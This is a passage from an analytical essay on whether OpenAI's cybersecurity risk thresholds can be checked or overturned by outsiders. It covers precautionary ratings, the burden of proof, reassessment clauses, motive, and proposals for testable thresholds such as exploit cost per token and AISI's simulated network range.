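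The argument that severe harm can't be measured is also awkward for OpenAI, because its framework tracks a risk only if it meets five conditions, one of which is measurability. A risk is measurable if tests that "closely track the potential for the severe harm" exist or OpenAI can build them.

Defenders also argue that OpenAI has repeatedly reached verdicts that were to its own disadvantage. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High without definitive evidence, which obliged it to have safeguards in place before release. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out Critical for Astra. OpenAI said it had reached this conclusion only the night before, based on expert assessments and evaluations from the previous few days, and that it was pausing any internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September it rated Astra Critical.

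On 18 August, OpenAI wrote that meeting the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" and that many of Astra's workloads were still on hold. It had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Monitoring a workload added roughly 20% to the computing power it used. Not all of this was due to the rating, because OpenAI was also responding to the break-in at Hugging Face.

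OpenAI's thresholds are not so flexible that no model ever reaches them. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI warned of rising bioweapons risk in June 2025 and in July released ChatGPT Agent, which it rated High. OpenAI gave its cyber warning in December 2025 and rated GPT-5.3-Codex High about two months later.

A sceptic can answer that an alarming rating also advertises a powerful product, particularly to customers who buy security tools. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber in November despite its Critical rating. But months of delay and paused training are hard to explain as mere advertising.

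A better reply is that these cases concern new models that OpenAI rated on evidence it gathered or commissioned. OpenAI did not change a released model's rating in response to an outsider's finding in any of them. The cases show that OpenAI can rate a new model higher than an earlier one, but they leave open whether anyone else can overturn a rating.

### What "cannot rule out" does to the burden of proof

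If a developer treats a model as High only when the evidence shows that it is, the critic carries the burden of proof, and a find without an exploit falls well short of meeting it. A developer that instead treats a model as High whenever it can't rule that out takes on the burden itself. When it gives a below-threshold verdict, it is claiming that it looked for the ability and ruled it out. A critic can challenge that claim just by showing that the developer's reasons were bad. Heelan's find did roughly that, since it mostly undercut OpenAI's tests.

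Suppose unnecessary safeguards would cost a company *C*, and leaving out necessary ones would cause a loss *L*. If the probability that the model is over the threshold is *p*, safeguards are worth having when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or when *p* is greater than *C* ÷ (*C* + *L*). If *L* is 19 times *C*, the company should use safeguards at any probability above 5%.

Say the company starts at 2%. An outsider then makes a find that would certainly happen with a model over the threshold, and would happen 30% of the time with a model below it. The probability rises to

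0.02 × 1 ÷ (0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.3) ≈ 0.064

or 6.4%. The model is still very probably below the threshold, so the find is nowhere near a refutation. But the company should now add safeguards, or do enough further testing to bring the probability back down. If the find would have happened 95% of the time anyway, the probability rises only to about 2.1% and nothing needs to change. A precautionary standard therefore makes surprising finds matter a great deal more and leaves routine ones about as unimportant as before.

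OpenAI hasn't committed to this standard for every model. Its governance framework mentions precautionary ratings only as something OpenAI has done, without requiring them. Because OpenAI treats its test results as lower bounds, it would also need to say how unlikely it must be that a model has reached the threshold before rating the model below it, and it gives no figure.

OpenAI rated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High in November 2025. In December it said it was planning as though each new model could reach High, but it still rated GPT-5.2-Codex below that level. In February 2026 it rated GPT-5.3-Codex High as a precaution. Readers can't tell whether OpenAI had ruled out High for the first two models or only lacked proof that they had reached it, so they also can't tell how much a zero-day found with either one should have counted against its rating.

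A precautionary rating is itself almost impossible to disprove. No experiment could show that OpenAI was wrong to be unsure about Astra in August. But a mistaken precautionary rating mainly harms the company and its customers, whereas a mistaken below-threshold verdict puts everyone else at risk.

### Whether new evidence reopens a verdict

A verdict could be open to correction even if nobody can say beforehand what would overturn it, as long as the company must reassess it when strong evidence appears. OpenAI's first framework came closest to this. OpenAI planned to keep a frequently updated scorecard of its models' risk levels, and the sources it named for updates included observed misuse and red-teaming by the wider community. It also explicitly treated a better way of eliciting an ability as a reason to revise an assessment. In one of the framework's worked examples, staff discovered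 a much more effective prompting technique and therefore forecast that a model in training would reach Critical in cybersecurity.

In the 2025 version, a Capabilities Report replaces the scorecard, and staff submit it before release. The framework covers new and updated deployments, including an old model that OpenAI offers in a significantly different way, such as by letting customers retrain it. OpenAI promises to watch for improvements in elicitation and to reassess its evaluations as needed. But the main text doesn't require a new rating when an outsider discovers something about a released model.

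OpenAI promises that if it finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards aren't working as expected, it will check the information and review whether the safeguards are sufficient. It could have used almost the same wording to make this promise about below-threshold verdicts.

The governance framework comes closer to such a promise, for models covered by the EU AI Act. OpenAI commits to reassess a model's risks and update its report on the model, as appropriate, if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting those risks has been "materially undermined". Its examples are further training, new uses or integrations that raise the risk, and a serious incident. An outsider's find isn't among them, though the wording could cover one.

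OpenAI also checks every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It will not consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, or if a more capable model is due within a month. The first exemption is poorly suited to zero-day finds. When Heelan found the kernel flaw, o3 hadn't changed, but he had discovered something about what it could already do. The second exemption could apply often because new models come out so quickly. By the time React's maintainers published MacPherson's finds, OpenAI was close to launching the successor to the model he had used.

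OpenAI also commits to documenting its justification when it accepts a model's risks, along with "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". This list of conditions is close to what Stein-Perlman asked for. Publishing it could help critics considerably, but OpenAI doesn't promise to do so in that passage.

Google DeepMind has a similar gap. It assesses a model before its first release, and assesses later versions if they have meaningful new capabilities that could undermine the case for accepting the risk. It also says it reviews external evaluations and monitoring after release "as appropriate", so an outside find could reach the people who make the decision, but they can choose how to respond.

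### What is known about motive

OpenAI's 2023 framework contains the most direct evidence of why the company gave isolated finds so little weight. In explaining the Low level, OpenAI wrote "We exclude vulnerability discovery", reasoning that the harm comes more from building an exploit and using it on a target than from identifying individual flaws. Under that text, a model could have found many zero-days and still been rated Low in cybersecurity.

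OpenAI published this seventeen months before Heelan's find, so it can't have invented the distinction to explain away his find. Its stated reason is also respectable, and is essentially the defenders' argument about the later stages of an attack. That may not be the real reason, but OpenAI said plainly that discovery alone would not count, which would be strange if it wanted to keep the threshold obscure. The 2025 text names discovery and joins it to exploitation, which gives finds slightly more weight but is less clear about them.

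Critics can argue that companies have an incentive to write loose thresholds, because a below-threshold verdict spares them the cost of safeguards. The law may add another reason. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework, so a company that commits to less is at less risk of a fine. Stelling and colleagues note that what would count as a violation is legally unclear. The law can hardly explain OpenAI's wording of April 2025, since California enacted it later that year, but it may affect how companies write the next versions.

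*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes the strongest claims about motive, saying that OpenAI abandons its promises when convenient and deceives outsiders about how much it prioritises safety. The neglected audit promise gives some support to the first accusation, but it doesn't show why OpenAI chose the words "operationally relevant". The author also objects that the High threshold sounds vague and requires automation, and that the Critical threshold sounds extremely high, but these objections don't address OpenAI's reasons for the wording.

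Stelling and colleagues found that some companies' commitments had weakened over time without clear justification, but they also suggest that leaving room for discretion may be pragmatic when the science is uncertain. OpenAI acknowledged this uncertainty in 2023, when it called its own risk levels "speculative". None of this is direct evidence, such as an internal message or an admission, that anyone wanted the thresholds to be hard to disprove.

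OpenAI's conduct in August and September 2026 counts against the accusation. In April 2025 it had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, which would have given it a chance to redefine that level. By mid-August it was planning changes, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that it was already rewriting the document. Two weeks later it rated Astra Critical under the old wording. If OpenAI had been determined to avoid the rating, it could have changed the definition first.

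The claim that the thresholds are hard to disprove is largely right, at least for outsiders and for finds that stop short of an exploit, but it is unproven that they were written that way on purpose. The difficulty of disproving them matters more to someone deciding whether to trust a verdict, because even an honest company can write a threshold that nobody outside it can check.

### Thresholds that outsiders could test

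The easiest proposal to adopt is Heelan's, that developers report how many tokens they spent attacking hard targets and how many exploits they got. Heelan argues that puzzles, synthetic exercises and old vulnerabilities are weak evidence of whether a model can find and exploit zero-days in hard targets.

His costs show how many tokens a company would have to use for a report of no exploits to mean much. He paid roughly $1 per million tokens with Opus 4.5. Suppose a company uses 10 billion tokens, at a cost of about $10,000, and finds no exploit. If exploits turn up at a constant average rate, the same statistical standard as before can't rule out a rate of up to 3.7 exploits per 10 billion tokens. An attacker might then get one for about $2,700, so the result offers little reassurance. If the company finds none after a trillion tokens, or about $1 million, the lowest price per exploit compatible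 with that result rises to about $270,000.

These figures apply only to the method and targets the company tried, and someone with a better agent might pay much less. But an outsider who produced an exploit for $500 would have contradicted a specific published number.

A report of this kind becomes a threshold only when the company also says what price would change its verdict. The choice of target also matters. Heelan was almost certain that agents built on Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 could produce working exploits for a huge number of home routers and internet cameras in under a week. A company that tested only browsers would miss this capability, and whether it should count depends on what the company is worried about.

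Anterola and colleagues propose a specific threshold as a minimum for all companies. A model would trigger extra safeguards once it can complete all 32 steps of The Last Ones, AISI's simulated network attack. The tester would fix the number of attempts and the software around the model in advance, and set the token budget at 100 million. Fixing the budget matters because models do better with more tokens. The researchers cite gains of up to 59% when the budget rises from 10 million to 100 million.

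They chose the first completion as the threshold because no model before 2026 had managed one, and because a threshold between none and some is harder to dispute than a particular percentage. The choice also helps in practice, because sources disagree about whether GPT-5.5 finished the range once, twice or three times in ten attempts, and any of these counts would meet the threshold.

One lucky run is enough to decide the outcome, although the rule was meant to prevent this. The rule applies only when the lower end of the exact 95% (Clopper–Pearson) interval for the success rate is above zero, but a single success always puts it above zero. For one success in ten attempts, the lower end is about 0.25%, and for one in a thousand it is still positive. The statistical condition therefore adds nothing to the requirement of one success.

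The number of attempts then matters. A model with a true success rate of 3% has a 26% chance of crossing the threshold in 10 attempts and a 95% chance in 100. Companies would have a reason to prefer tests with few attempts, and the paper requires the number of attempts to be fixed beforehand but doesn't specify it.

A stricter rule could require the lower end to exceed 5%, which takes at least three successes in ten attempts. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested would have qualified.

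The paper makes a similar mistake with failures. Its table puts the success rates of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex below 5% because each failed all ten attempts, but ten failures out of ten are compatible with a success rate of up to 31%. The 15 failures it lists for Opus 4.5 are compatible with a rate of up to 22%. A tester would need 72 failures in a row to lower that limit to 5%. Critics find the same error in developers' verdicts, where a few failures are taken as proof of inability.

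A more testable threshold can be less cautious than a vague one. GPT-5.3-Codex never finished The Last Ones, so it would not have met the proposed minimum threshold, but OpenAI treated it as High under its own vaguer wording. The researchers present their threshold as a minimum, and companies can set stricter ones.

They also make vulnerability discovery a separate, higher level, between assisted operations and autonomous intrusion into hardened targets. They judge that AI systems have already reached this level for open-source software, citing TitanCA, a set of cooperating agents that found 203 confirmed zero-days. An outsider's find could then count as evidence about discovery without anyone having to argue that it proves the other capabilities. An outsider still couldn't easily check the lowest level, because nobody independent had yet replicated AISI's results, and no authority can currently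 enforce a floor of this kind.

Google DeepMind's threshold is about uplift, which neither proposal measures. The natural test is a controlled trial in which testers randomly assign volunteers to work with or without the model, give everyone the same simulated target and time limit, and compare the results.

OpenAI sketched two such comparisons in 2023. In one, security professionals would look for bugs in badly configured web servers with and without GPT's help. In the other, people would compete in a hacking challenge with and without ChatGPT. OpenAI offered both as examples of evidence that might support a Low rating, with "X%" in place of actual results. The first measures how many bugs people find, which is odd because the document excludes vulnerability discovery. The evidence OpenAI later gave for its verdict on o3 came from tests of the model working alone.

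The uplift figures that Anterola and colleagues use also don't come from trials. For one of their nine attack scenarios, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized firm, human experts had estimated the uplift through structured rounds of forecasting. These estimates are informed opinion, so they can't settle a disagreement between a company and a critic.

Trials are slow and expensive. If 20% of moderately skilled people could complete a simulated attack unaided and 40% could with the model, testers would need about 80 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. By the time they had recruited 160 suitable volunteers, the developer might have released another model. The result would also apply only to people of similar skill, so a trial with graduates wouldn't show how much the model helps someone like Heelan. To measure that, testers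 would have to run a separate trial with experts, who are harder to recruit, and ask them to search for unknown flaws.
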